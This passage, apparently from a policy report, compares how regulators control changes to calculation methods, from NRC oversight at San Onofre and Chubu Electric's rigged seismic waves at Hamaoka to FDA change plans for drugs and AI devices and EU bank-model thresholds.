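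The NRC Office of the Inspector General objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, not a "similar" one. The office also noted that the team had never determined whether the replacement as a whole needed an amendment.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had already argued in June 2012 that it did. An analysis the group published marked criterion (viii) as met in most of the cases it considered. The Commission referred this part of the group's complaint to its staff as a petition, which any member of the public can use to raise a safety concern. By late 2014 the staff had twice extended their deadline for a proposed decision, most recently to February 2015.

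### Why the 2009 inspection missed the problems

An NRC team had looked at Edison's file before the new generators went into Unit 2. Three inspectors visited in August and September 2009 and reviewed 35 items, including the generator file. Two of them had qualified about 14 months earlier and the third was still in training. The inspector responsible for the generator file had joined straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on the file. The team reported no significant findings, and in March 2010 the NRC relied partly on that result in another report on the replacement.

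Five years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General compared the same evaluation with San Onofre's safety analysis report. In one section of that report, it found at least 14 changes of method that Edison's screening had not listed. An experienced NRC inspector thought at least 15 of the 41 computer codes in the section should have gone through screening and evaluation. When the office showed some of the omissions to the inspector from 2009, he said he would now question the licensee about them and issue a violation if it had no justification.

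The office called the 2009 inspection a missed opportunity and found no assurance that the NRC had reached the right conclusion. That criticism seems fair, although the later reviewers knew the generators had failed and had one file to study rather than 35 items. One of them said the inspection didn't allow enough hours for a good review of such a file. The NRC now allows five hours per review, which would be even less time.

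NRC staff replied in August 2014 that they lacked the information to say whether Edison should have listed the 14 changes. They wrote that some might have been properly screened out, and that section 50.59 doesn't require a licensee to document its screening. They added that the inspection programme covers only small samples, so the agency unsurprisingly didn't have all the answers. Their reply was accurate, but it meant that nobody could establish whether Edison had complied.

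NRC managers disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the 2012 team thought it had not, based on the evidence the inspectors had reviewed, but accepted that sampling could have missed something. The acting head of the reactor office said he couldn't tell. A former deputy head of the regional office believed, in hindsight, that Edison should have applied for one.

In March 2015, the NRC announced 17 actions from its own review of San Onofre, some of them meant to give better assurance that plants comply with section 50.59 (NRC, 2015). Edison's position on the methods had not changed since its 2009 evaluation, in which it concluded that no amendment was necessary.

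### What damaged the tubes

World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC blamed the tube wear on vibration caused by modifications to the generators' design. In December 2013 the agency issued a finding of low to moderate safety significance against Edison for failing to verify the design of Unit 3's generators against the flow of steam and water and the resulting vibration. This violated the rules on design control and was separate from the minor violation of section 50.59, which concerned the reasons recorded in a file.

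The switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS did not make the tubes vibrate. The tubes would have worn in the same way if the NRC had approved ABAQUS in 2009 and Edison had installed the same generators. As one NRC branch chief said, errors in carrying out the section 50.59 process don't directly count against the design.

The two problems could still be connected, because NRC reviewers would have seen the design if Edison had applied for an amendment. The former head of the regional office thought they would have questioned one design figure. Edison had accepted that steam could fill up to 95% of the space in part of the generator, when no other plant went above 90%. Water damps vibration better than steam, so the figure was relevant. But he also said that an amendment review would not have validated the design, and the managers who called the design unacceptable did so after it had failed. The evidence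 supports only the conclusion that a review might have found the fault.

The NRC did not approve the San Onofre generators. Edison used section 50.59 so that it could proceed without approval, and the inspectors checked whether it had been entitled to do so. The former regional head described the weakness of that check, saying of a licensee's inputs that "if they say the right things, it will pass 50.59." Some press coverage confused the inspection with approval. Lee (2014), in *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators*, wrote that regulators had "agreed to pre-approve" the generators.

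### Old records, insiders and outsiders

Someone found the 14 unlisted changes by comparing two documents that were both available in 2009. NRC project managers are supposed to make a similar comparison whenever a licensee sends an updated safety analysis report. They have 90 days to review the update, and should read it alongside the licensee's summary of changes made without approval. The NRC Office of the Inspector General checked 21 recent updates and found that project managers had reviewed only 5 on time. Another 9 reviews had taken more than a year, and only two reviews mentioned the summary of changes. San Onofre had submitted six updates in ten years, and the NRC had documented reviews of two. Two project managers said that these reviews were a low priority.

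Comparison reveals more when the regulator obtains the original records, such as instrument readings or a program's input files. A licensee can describe its old method in a report while using the new one, but its input files will show what it ran. The regulator can also repeat the calculation. If the invented licensee reports 78 and claims to have used its old method, an independent calculation by that method should give about 92. Some countries have had a separate technical body for this work, as France did until it merged its institute into the regulator in 2025. A recalculation doesn't depend on the licensee being honest about its method, but it takes skilled people and reliable inputs, so no regulator can do it for every change.

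An employee who knows what happened can tell inspectors where to look, and if the tip names a file, they don't need to sample. George Galatis did this in the 1990s when he complained about refuelling at the Millstone nuclear plant. American nuclear workers can raise a concern with their employer or take it directly to the NRC, and section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations bars employers from punishing them for it. The protection is imperfect, since an employee may have to prove that a lost promotion was retaliation. It also helps only when somebody has recognised the problem, and an engineer who honestly misreads the rule won't know there is anything to report.

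People can also complain about the regulator to the Inspector General's office, which is part of the NRC but works independently of the staff it examines. The office's *NRC OIG Issues an Event Inquiry Report on Findings Regarding Diablo Canyon* (2022) describes an inquiry into another Californian plant, which followed multiple allegations about the NRC's oversight. For San Onofre, the office interviewed 30 NRC employees and 4 current or former Edison employees, and asked specialists to read the file again. Such an inquiry can reveal why inspectors missed something, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong. The San Onofre report came out more than a year after Edison had decided to close the plant.

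### Penalties when no harm followed

A licensee that makes a change without a required amendment has broken section 50.59, even if the change turns out to be safe. The NRC penalises this because the licensee prevented the agency from reviewing the change beforehand. If penalties depended on harm, a licensee could skip the review and usually avoid a penalty.

When a violation is unlikely to be detected, a fine has to be much larger than the savings to deter it. If a licensee would save $1 million by not applying for an amendment and has a 19% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed about $5 million for the licensee to lose money on average. The law caps NRC fines at a few hundred thousand dollars per violation per day, so a fine for one day would be far too small, though a long violation could cost much more. An order to shut down would usually matter more to the licensee than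 either fine.

The NRC's Enforcement Policy has four severity levels, with Level I the most serious, and a class of minor violations below them. For a breach of section 50.59, the level depends largely on how much the change mattered to safety. The level can be raised if the breach was wilful, which under the policy includes careless disregard as well as deliberate misconduct.

| State of mind | An example at the invented plant | What the NRC can do |
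|---|---|---|
| Error | An engineer reads the rule carefully and wrongly concludes that the new method has approval | Record a minor or Level IV violation if the safety significance is low, often without a fine |
| Careless disregard | The engineer suspects that the method needs approval and doesn't check | Treat the violation as wilful, raise its severity and consider a fine |
| Deliberate misconduct | A manager knows that it needs approval and has the record written to hide this | Raise the severity further, bar the manager from nuclear work and refer the case for criminal prosecution |

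Leniency towards honest errors encourages licensees to admit them. In the quarter of the 2009 San Onofre inspection, for example, the NRC issued no formal citation for four findings from other inspections, because they had very low safety significance and Edison had entered them in its own system for correcting problems. An engineer who makes a mistake usually leaves an honest record for an inspector to find. Regulators treat deliberate concealment more harshly partly because falsifying that record makes the problem harder to detect.

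To prove intent, the NRC's Office of Investigations needs evidence of what people knew, such as emails and interviews. *Closure of Investigation*, the NRC's letter to Edison of 20 October 2014, concerns an inquiry into whether the company had wilfully failed to give the agency complete and accurate information. Investigators have less evidence when a change goes no further than screening. Section 50.59 doesn't require a licensee to keep a record of its screening, so a missing file may not show whether the engineers concealed a change, judged it harmless or never considered it.

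## What happened when hidden method changes were discovered?

Chubu Electric Power, the utility that serves central Japan, told its regulator that it used one method to calculate earthquake shaking at its Hamaoka nuclear plant, but its engineers used two others for about ten years. An outside contractor ran the calculations and wrote reports on them, so a good deal of evidence survives.

Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut down the plant's three working reactors in 2011, at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. To restart any of them, Chubu had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's nuclear regulator, under stricter rules that took effect in 2013. It applied for Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

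### The method that Chubu described

An applicant has to work out the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. Engineers use it to calculate whether each building, pipe and tank would survive. If the figure is too low, every safety margin calculated from it looks larger than it is.

Chubu produced many of its figures by simulating a large earthquake as the sum of many small ones along a fault. The simulation uses random numbers, for example to decide where in each patch of the fault the waves start, so every run gives a different wave. Chubu needed a single wave for each case, because engineers test a computer model of a building by feeding an actual wave into it.

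At a review meeting in January 2019, Chubu told the NRA that it chose that wave by running the simulation 20 times with different random numbers, averaging the results, and taking the wave closest to the average as the "representative wave". It compared the waves by their response spectra, which show how strongly each wave would shake simple structures that sway at different speeds. By the end of the review, Chubu had presented 225 representative waves, each for a different combination of fault and assumptions.

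Chubu Electric described the engineers' actual procedure in *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), an interim report it sent to the NRA and the industry ministry on 31 March 2026.

### Picking a set, and picking the wave first

By about 2012, the engineers were making many sets of 20 waves. They might combine ten starting values for one group of random numbers with ten for another, which gives 100 sets and 2,000 waves. They found the wave closest to the average in each set, then picked one of the 100 sets and presented only that one to the NRA.

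Around 2018 they also began to choose the representative wave before assembling the set it would represent. When none of the 100 sets offered a suitable wave, they put the data for all 2,000 waves into a spreadsheet and extracted those that fitted under a design curve, which Chubu had set by a simpler method. They plotted these waves and chose one, then searched the 2,000 for 19 others that would make the chosen wave the closest to the average.

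They expected severe shaking from some earthquakes in which two faults rupture together, so they skipped checking whether any ordinary set of waves would do. Instead, they looked straight away for waves that stayed within a threshold, such as 1.1 times the design curve, and chose one. Before adopting it, they checked it with the staff responsible for the earthquake design of the plant's equipment and buildings. This gave the designers a say in the assumed shaking, which was supposed to determine their design. By March, Chubu had not established who took part or how much people in other departments knew.

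A hypothetical example shows how much selection can change the result. Suppose the waves from one simulated earthquake have an average peak of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 160 gal. (A gal is an acceleration of 1 cm/s², and 1,000 gal is slightly more than the acceleration of gravity.) The average of 20 waves varies much less than a single wave, so the representative wave's peak varies by only about 40 gal between sets. An engineer who makes one set, as Chubu said it did, will usually get a peak between 960 and 1,040 gal.

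The lowest of 100 normally distributed results lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. An engineer who makes 100 sets and keeps the lowest will therefore get about this:

1,000 − (2.5 × 40) = 900 gal

Suppose the plant can only withstand a peak of 800. Even the lowest of the 100 sets is too high. But a single wave at 800 is only 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, and about 210 of the 2,000 waves are lower. The engineer can pick a wave with a peak of 800, then easily find 19 others whose average is about the same.

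| What the engineer does | Peak of the representative wave |
|---|---|
| Makes one set and takes the wave closest to its average | Usually 960–1,040 gal |
| Makes 100 sets and keeps the lowest result | About 900 gal |
| Picks the wave first from 2,000, then finds 19 others to match | 800 gal, or lower |

The example suggests why picking a set might have stopped being enough for Chubu's engineers, but it is not an estimate for Hamaoka. A real wave moves in three directions and has many frequencies, and it can be weak at one frequency and strong at another. The engineers also wanted a "suitable" wave, which was not necessarily the lowest.

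Chubu's description would have looked true to anyone who checked the 20 waves it presented, because the representative wave was the closest to their average. The NRA didn't know that there were other sets of waves, or that the engineers had sometimes chosen the 20 to produce that average.

### How many results were affected

For the interim report, Chubu went through the contractor's records of the 225 cases.

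| What the records show | Cases |
|---|---|
| The engineers made many sets and picked one | At least 105 |
| The engineers picked the wave first | At least 3 |
| The engineers made many sets and took the wave with the same random numbers as in a related case | 31 |
| The engineers made one set, with a related case's random numbers, and took the wave closest to its average | 9 |
| The records don't settle how the engineers chose | 77 |

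In interviews in December 2025, staff said they had picked the wave first in 80 cases, but the records confirmed only 3. The other 77 may well be the 77 undetermined cases, since the numbers match.

There was a technical reason for reusing random numbers in the 31 cases. To find out what happens when a fault releases more stress, it makes sense to keep everything else the same. But if engineers had hand-picked the wave in the original case, the variant also reflected that choice. The last 9 cases come closest to what Chubu had told the NRA.

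A committee of outside lawyers later found at least 208 improper cases out of 225, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). That figure includes false explanations and concealment. It exceeds the combined total of the 105 cases and the 80 from the interviews, which would be 185 if none overlapped.

The effect on the plant's safety is much less clear than the number of cases. Chubu wrote in March that it had not confirmed how its choices affected the representative waves, or what results a proper method would give. The contractor's reports left out the sets that the engineers had rejected, so nobody can look up the alternatives there. Somebody would have to rerun the simulations by the method Chubu described to get the comparison that a parallel run could have provided several years earlier.

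In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article published by the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, Kamisawa (2026) guesses that the engineers wanted to avoid greatly exceeding the peaks of Chubu's design curve for the ground under Units 1 to 4, which were 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. The strongest motion that Chubu reported for one important fault had peaks of 1,115 and 535 gal, which fits the guess but doesn't prove it.

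### A stricter assumption and a more convenient wave

That fault, A-17, lies just west of the plant. Chubu at first doubted that part of the structure was an active fault, but agreed in June 2016 to treat it as one after the NRA asked for a more careful assessment. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to study an earthquake on A-17 in detail and to assume that ruptures near the site could come closer to the surface than 8 km. Chubu changed the figure to 5 km that August.

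A shallower rupture would generally shake the plant harder, and Chubu had to redo its calculations. According to Chubu Electric, its engineers began to pick the wave first at this point. The NRA could see in Chubu's documents the more cautious assumption it had secured, but it couldn't see the choice of wave, which the engineers could use to offset that assumption. A regulator can therefore spend years arguing over the inputs to a calculation without controlling the result.

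The outside committee thought some departments probably underestimated the shaking because senior management was pressing them over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). But top management had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team working on the review.

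People inside the company objected. In August 2018, someone in the nuclear civil engineering department, which did the earthquake work, pointed out that the review documents didn't explain how the department selected the representative waves. Five months later, Chubu gave the NRA the false explanation. Others in the department repeatedly said that the documents should describe what the engineers were actually doing, but nobody changed them. According to World Nuclear News, senior management dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021.

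### What the quality system lacked

Japanese law requires each nuclear licensee to write an operational safety programme and get the NRA's approval for it. The programme sets out how the licensee will plan, carry out and check work that affects safety. Like the "arrangements" under a British site licence, it regulates how the company works more than which technical method it uses. Hamaoka's programme includes the plant's quality management system.

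Under that system, Chubu Electric should have had a written plan for the ground-motion work, covering requirements, people and resources, procedure, acceptance criteria and the records to keep. The company found that it had never written one. Its engineers gave the contractor instructions in meetings and by email, without a detailed specification or an approved document. A few people in the department reviewed the choice of representative waves but didn't write down their reasons.

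Chubu didn't apply its stricter process for design work to the ground motion figure, because its quality system defined design as the design of reactor facilities and the company regarded the ground motion as a premise of that design. All the earthquake design depended on this figure, yet it had weaker controls than the equipment designed using it.

The department's quality assurance staff failed to challenge the missing plan. In June 2018, after the NRA complained that Chubu's documents were missing evidence, Chubu also appointed experienced in-house experts from outside the ground-motion team to review them. For a long time, no written rule governed these checks, and no rule required the manager who approved a document to confirm that anyone had dealt with the experts' comments.

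If a written plan had specified one set of 20, anyone who saw that the contractor had produced 100 could have noticed the mismatch. A plan would also have made it harder for the engineers to tell themselves they were only using their judgement, although engineers prepared to rig a wave might have ignored it. The lack of records later hampered the investigation too. According to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*, Chubu acknowledged that it had limited material to examine because it had not documented its criteria for selecting waves.

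Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering at Nagaoka University of Technology, told The Japan News (*Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026) that ground-motion work is so specialised that a lack of oversight within the company may have allowed misconduct to grow. That seems plausible, although the objections since 2018 show that some colleagues understood the problem.

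Chubu departed from the method it had explained during a review, before the NRA had approved the restart, rather than from a method in a licence that was in force. Change control of the kind in section 50.59 would not have fitted this case, because it starts from a method that the regulator has already relied on in granting a licence. The closest American rule is section 50.9, on complete and accurate information. But Hamaoka's operational safety programme was in force, and Chubu accepts that it lacked a plan the programme required.

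### From a tip to the contractor's reports

The NRA learned of the problem from a tip in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud* (2026). ABC News describes the source as a whistleblower. When the tip came, the NRA had been reviewing Hamaoka for 11 years. It had broadly accepted the design basis ground motion in September 2023.

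The NRA's staff contacted Chubu on 15 May 2025 and met its engineers on 21 May. After the meeting, Chubu's president heard that the engineers could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds, but nobody told him of any suspected misconduct. Further meetings followed in July and September.

At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, Chubu again explained how it had selected the waves. This time the NRA's staff asked for the contracts or other papers showing what Chubu had told its contractor to do, and for the contractor's reports showing which waves had been selected. They also wanted to check the originals.

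On 25 and 26 November, less than four weeks later, the civil engineering department went to the company's compliance division. The department said the contractor's reports revealed the practice of picking a set, and that it could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation. On 1 December it reported that engineers had also picked waves first. The president heard about both the next day and ordered an investigation. Chubu told the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

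The NRA had spent more than five months asking Chubu to explain its method, and Chubu had kept giving explanations. Requesting the contractor's reports worked because an outside firm had written them at the time of the calculations, so Chubu's engineers could not easily change them, although they could prepare a new slide for each meeting.

NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka called the affair "a fabrication of screening data" on 7 January, according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026), and said the NRA would suspend its review. A week later the NRA formally demanded a report from Chubu. On 26 January its inspectors went to the company's headquarters in Nagoya to examine documents and interview employees.

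The inspectors found that the misconduct had continued after the questions began, a finding the NRA's staff presented on 1 July, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that they also found Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation started. "We suspect there was a cover-up," Yamanaka said, and he told the staff to find out whether executives were involved. If nobody can recover the overwritten data, the NRA may never find out how wrong the results were.

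### The consequences for Chubu

The outside committee delivered its report on 11 September 2026. Three days later, Chubu said it would withdraw its applications for both reactors because of serious doubts about the reliability of the documents. President Kingo Hayashi and chairman Satoru Katsuno resigned at the end of the month. Hayashi said that Chubu would apply again after reforming itself, but it would have to do so without the results of a review that had lasted more than 12 years. At the end of October, *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reported that the company would book a special loss of 380 billion yen.

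On 6 November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations and submit a plan to prevent further misconduct, as The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reported. The company submitted the plan on 26 November and disciplined seven former executives the same day. According to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), a Jiji Press report, a former head of the civil engineering department must return half of two years' salary. Chubu asked Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, to voluntarily return the equivalent of half of six months' pay. It did not punish Hayashi because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

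In January the NRA had discussed much heavier sanctions, including refusing the restart and revoking the plant's installation permit. Chubu withdrew its applications, so the NRA could no longer refuse them. A company that expects to lose can therefore withdraw to avoid a formal refusal and keep the option of applying again. The lost review and the special loss must still have cost Chubu far more than the ministry's order did.

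### Should the NRA have checked the source data?

Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu produced them, and that its failure to do so calls its purpose into question. The NRA had a particular reason to look closely at the new results, because Chubu had recalculated them in response to the NRA's request for stricter assumptions.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 第1191回 議事録* (2023), the minutes of the meeting on 29 September 2023, shows that a reviewer did examine how Chubu chose simulated results for use in the design. Chubu presented 162 results for the western part of the site, of which 62 exceeded its design curve at some frequency, and selected 23 of these. The reviewer went through the selection carefully and asked how Chubu made sure it hadn't missed any. He even had Chubu correct the logic of a flow chart,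 while acknowledging that this would not change the result.

The reviewer was checking how Chubu chose 23 waves from 162, but the hidden choice came earlier, when Chubu's engineers narrowed thousands of waves to those 162. If they had picked weak waves for some cases, those cases might have stayed under the design curve when they should have exceeded it, and even a perfect check of the later selection would not have revealed that. Chubu had described its method falsely at earlier meetings, where the NRA discussed the individual results.

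In the NRA's defence, it could not have read everything. After the scandal broke, Chubu searched its Unit 4 application for similar problems, checking about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of technical records, not counting the ground-motion work. By March it had found no other cases. This is fairly weak evidence that there were none, because the groups that wrote the documents were the first to check them, and Chubu acknowledged that some misconduct might have left no trace in the records.

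However, the NRA would not have needed to read everything. The contractor's records show one of the hidden methods in at least 108 of the 225 cases. An inspector could have picked 5 cases at random and asked for the original report on each.

Chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (117/225 × 116/224 × 115/223 × 114/222 × 113/221) ≈ 0.96

The inspector would have had a 96% chance of opening at least one report that showed the problem, but would still have had to recognise it. Random samples are poor at finding two mistakes among hundreds of changes, as at an American plant, but very good at finding a practice that affects half the cases. The criticism of the NRA therefore seems right to me, at least in this narrower form. If the NRA had requested a few original reports before it accepted the ground motion in 2023, this would have taken little effort and would probably have exposed the method two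 years earlier.

### Tsuruga 2 and Fukushima Daiichi 1

The NRA had already dealt with altered records at another plant. Japan Atomic Power Company wanted to restart Tsuruga 2, where the main dispute was whether a fault under the reactor might be active. In 2020, NRA reviewers noticed that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock from boreholes, replacing what geologists had recorded by eye with microscope results, without keeping the original descriptions beside them. The microscope results may well be better, but the change affected evidence about the fault, and the reviewers could no longer see how the two methods differed.

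The reviewers found this without a tip, by comparing new documents with older ones. The NRA suspended the review in 2021 while it inspected the company's quality controls, and again in 2023 after finding more errors. In November 2024 it refused the application because the company had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor, not as a penalty for the rewriting. This was the first refusal under the stricter rules.

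An older case, at Fukushima Daiichi 1, involved a physical test. To check a containment building for leaks, technicians raise the air pressure inside and measure how fast it falls. During tests in 1991 and 1992, the instruments read the pressure correctly, but people working for Tokyo Electric Power Company secretly pumped in extra air, which made the building seem to leak less than it did.

The manipulation was discovered in 2002, during a wider scandal over falsified inspection records at the company. The regulator at the time ordered Unit 1 to stay shut for a year, which deprived the company of the reactor's electricity. This was a more direct sanction than either Hamaoka or Tsuruga 2 received, but a shutdown order would have meant little at those plants, whose reactors had been idle since 2011.

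## How do regulators of medicines, cars and banks treat a changed method?

Section 50.59 requires an American nuclear licensee to compare results before and after it changes a calculation, but not when it changes a physical test. American drug rules do cover changes to tests, because a drug's quality is known largely from laboratory results. Medical device regulators can approve a series of changes before anyone makes them, and bank regulators grade a change partly by how much it alters the result.

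### Changing the test for an approved drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new medicine based on an application that includes how the company will test it. Suppose a tablet may contain no more than 0.20% of some impurity, and the company wants to replace the approved test for that impurity with a faster one.

A drug company must notify the FDA of every change to a condition established in its approved application, unless the application already allows that variation. Section 314.70 of the drug regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR), sorts these changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

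| Potential for harm | What the company must do | An example involving tests |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before selling the product made with the change | Most changes to the specifications in the application |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days | Dropping a test to match an official pharmacopoeia (a published book of drug standards) |
| Moderate, in a class the FDA has designated | Notify the FDA, then sell as soon as it receives the notice | Changing a method so that it gives increased assurance of quality |
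| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Revising an alternative test that gives at least the same assurance as the approved one |

Within the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval after all, or that information is missing. If it later rejects a change, it can order the company to stop distributing the product. The FDA created the basic division between prior approval, notice and annual report in 1985. It explained in the Federal Register that some changes have significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness, while others have less.

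Even the lightest route, the annual report, requires more than the brief summary a nuclear licensee submits under section 50.59. The drug company must fully describe the change, give the date it took effect and include the data from any studies of its effects. But the company chooses the category, so if it wrongly decides that a revised test is as good as the approved one, the FDA may not learn of the change for up to a year.

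A company can also lose the option of making changes without prior approval. If the FDA has significant questions about the integrity of the data behind an application and is assessing their validity, it treats changes to that drug as major and requires prior approval. Section 50.59 has no equivalent provision, so the operator of a plant whose records are under investigation judges changes by the same eight criteria as any other operator.

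### Which details of a method are binding

The description of a laboratory test may include dozens of details, such as the type of instrument, the temperature and the formula for the result. The company would have to report trivial adjustments if every detail were binding, but it could change almost everything without reporting it if only the test's name were binding. Section 50.59 similarly leaves open how much is binding when a safety analysis report only names a computer program.

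In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common technical guidelines, adopted *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management*, usually called Q12. The guideline introduced "established conditions", which A3P's *ICHQ12 Implementation from an Industry Perspective with a Focus on Established Conditions* explains are the parts of an application that the company can't change without a regulatory submission because they are necessary to assure quality. The draft guideline's examples included the elements of a laboratory test that make it work properly. The company proposes and justifies the established conditions, and the regulator decides whether to accept them.

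The annexes in EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* (2020) work through some invented examples. In one, a company blends a drug's active ingredient with other powders and must make sure the mixture is even. What it must report depends on how it controls the blending.

| How the company controls blending | To change the mixer's speed or time | To change how it measures evenness |
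|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, little studied | Moderate notification | Moderate notification |
| A range of settings that it has studied in detail | Moderate notification, if outside the range | It doesn't test evenness at this step |
| A sensor that measures evenness during blending | No report | Prior approval |

In the last row, the company may adjust the mixer freely because the sensor will show whether the powder is even. The sensor's method is then the main protection against a bad batch, so it gets the strictest control. Nuclear rules seldom set the level of control this way. The NRC has moved many test procedures out of the licence without considering how much else at the plant depends on the reading.

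The same reasoning appears in another example, about a drug made by living cells. The company needs prior approval to change the test for microbes in the main cell culture, because contamination there could be severe. It can change the microbe limit at a later purification step with a low-level notification, because it will test for microbes again in the steps that follow.

*The Role of Enhanced Analytical Procedure Development in Facilitating Post-Approval Changes* applies the method to a laboratory test, separating the details that are established conditions from those that aren't. A company is free to change a detail when it has evidence that the detail doesn't matter. This is better than relying on what a report happens to mention, which at a nuclear plant can leave a detail free to change because nobody wrote it down. But drug companies can only study the effects they think of, and a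 detail that looks harmless may matter once another part of the process changes.

According to ISPE's *ICH Q12*, an article from an association of pharmaceutical engineers, a draft of the guideline included a controversial provision for opting out. One prominent reason for the provision in some regions was that fewer change applications would mean less fee income for regulators.

### Why both tests get the same samples

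A company can show that a new test is as good as the old one by measuring the same samples with both. This method, called a parallel run, works much better than comparing this year's results with last year's.

Suppose the tablet's impurity varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, and each test has a random error of 0.005. The new test reads 0.01 too low. If the company runs the old test on ten batches and the new test on ten others, the difference between the two averages will have this standard error:

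√(2 × (0.03² + 0.005²) / 10) ≈ 0.014

The bias of 0.01 is smaller than that, so it would be lost in the variation between batches. If the company instead runs both tests on the same ten batches, that variation cancels out, and only the errors of the tests remain:

√(2 × 0.005² / 10) ≈ 0.002

The bias is now more than four times the standard error, and the company will almost certainly detect it. The company could still conclude that the old test was at fault. It can check by adding a known amount of the impurity to some samples and seeing which test recovers that amount. Nuclear engineers often can't check an accident calculation this way, because nobody has measured the true answer.

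The choice of samples matters too. Testing ten clean batches shows only that the old and new tests agree on clean tablets. If the new test misses an impurity that forms as tablets age, the company will find out only if it includes some old tablets in the comparison.

### Approving changes to an AI device in advance

Some medical devices contain AI models that their makers retrain as they collect more data. A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change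 Control Plans*, would extend similar advice to other devices.

A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes, the second describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA recommended that makers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

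At a webinar recorded in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials described a hypothetical device that highlights possible cancers in images. The device's plan lets the maker retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves alone) stay above set levels. If the retrained model is 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the old model's, the maker can release it and record the change in its own files. The maker would need a new submission to use the device with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

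Much of the plan describes how the maker will measure performance. The maker must set the method and the pass mark before it has any results, and keep the test data separate from the training data. It must also identify and justify any differences between these tests and the ones it used to get the device approved. Changing the plan, for instance to make a test easier, generally requires a new submission.

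The guidance also covers small changes that add up over time, which section 50.59 can miss. The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. If ten updates each reduce the device's sensitivity by 1%, comparing the tenth version with the ninth will show a loss of 1%, but comparing it with the original will show a loss of nearly 10%.

If a change fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Without that limit, it could repeat the test until the device passed. A change with a 20% chance of passing by luck on each attempt would have about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

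A maker that departs from its plan is worse off than one that never had a plan and follows the ordinary rules. Its device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) gives a similar warning in its summary of the current edition. Plans are optional, and a maker with an approved plan can still submit a particular change for review.

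The FDA's plan resembles the NRC's 2026 proposal to let licensees revise calculations under an approved programme, since in both cases the regulator approves a process and then lets the company make changes under it. The FDA's version is narrower because it approves named changes with pass marks, while the NRC would approve a way of judging whether methods are credible. The FDA's approach is safer when a maker can predict what it will want to change, as may be the case for some AI evaluations, but it is of little use for unforeseen changes.

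The FDA doesn't intend to review again whether the maker carried out an approved change properly. It relies on the maker's records, and an inspector who wants to check them faces the same sampling problem as an inspector at a nuclear plant. When Healthcare Dive covered the plans, the FDA had authorised some through all three of its main routes to market, but it had not yet authorised a device that keeps adapting in use, which is the hardest case.

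### Percentage thresholds for bank models

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Large European banks are allowed to use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are. A lower risk figure generally lets a bank operate with less capital, so banks always have a financial reason to prefer a model that produces lower figures.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 grades changes to these models. Some changes need the supervisor's permission whatever their effect, including a change in what counts as a borrower's default. For credit risk, the regulation also sets thresholds for the fall in "risk-weighted exposure", which is the bank's loans adjusted by the model's estimate of their risk.

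| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of at least 1.5% in the total for credit risk, or at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get permission first |
| A fall of at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months before |
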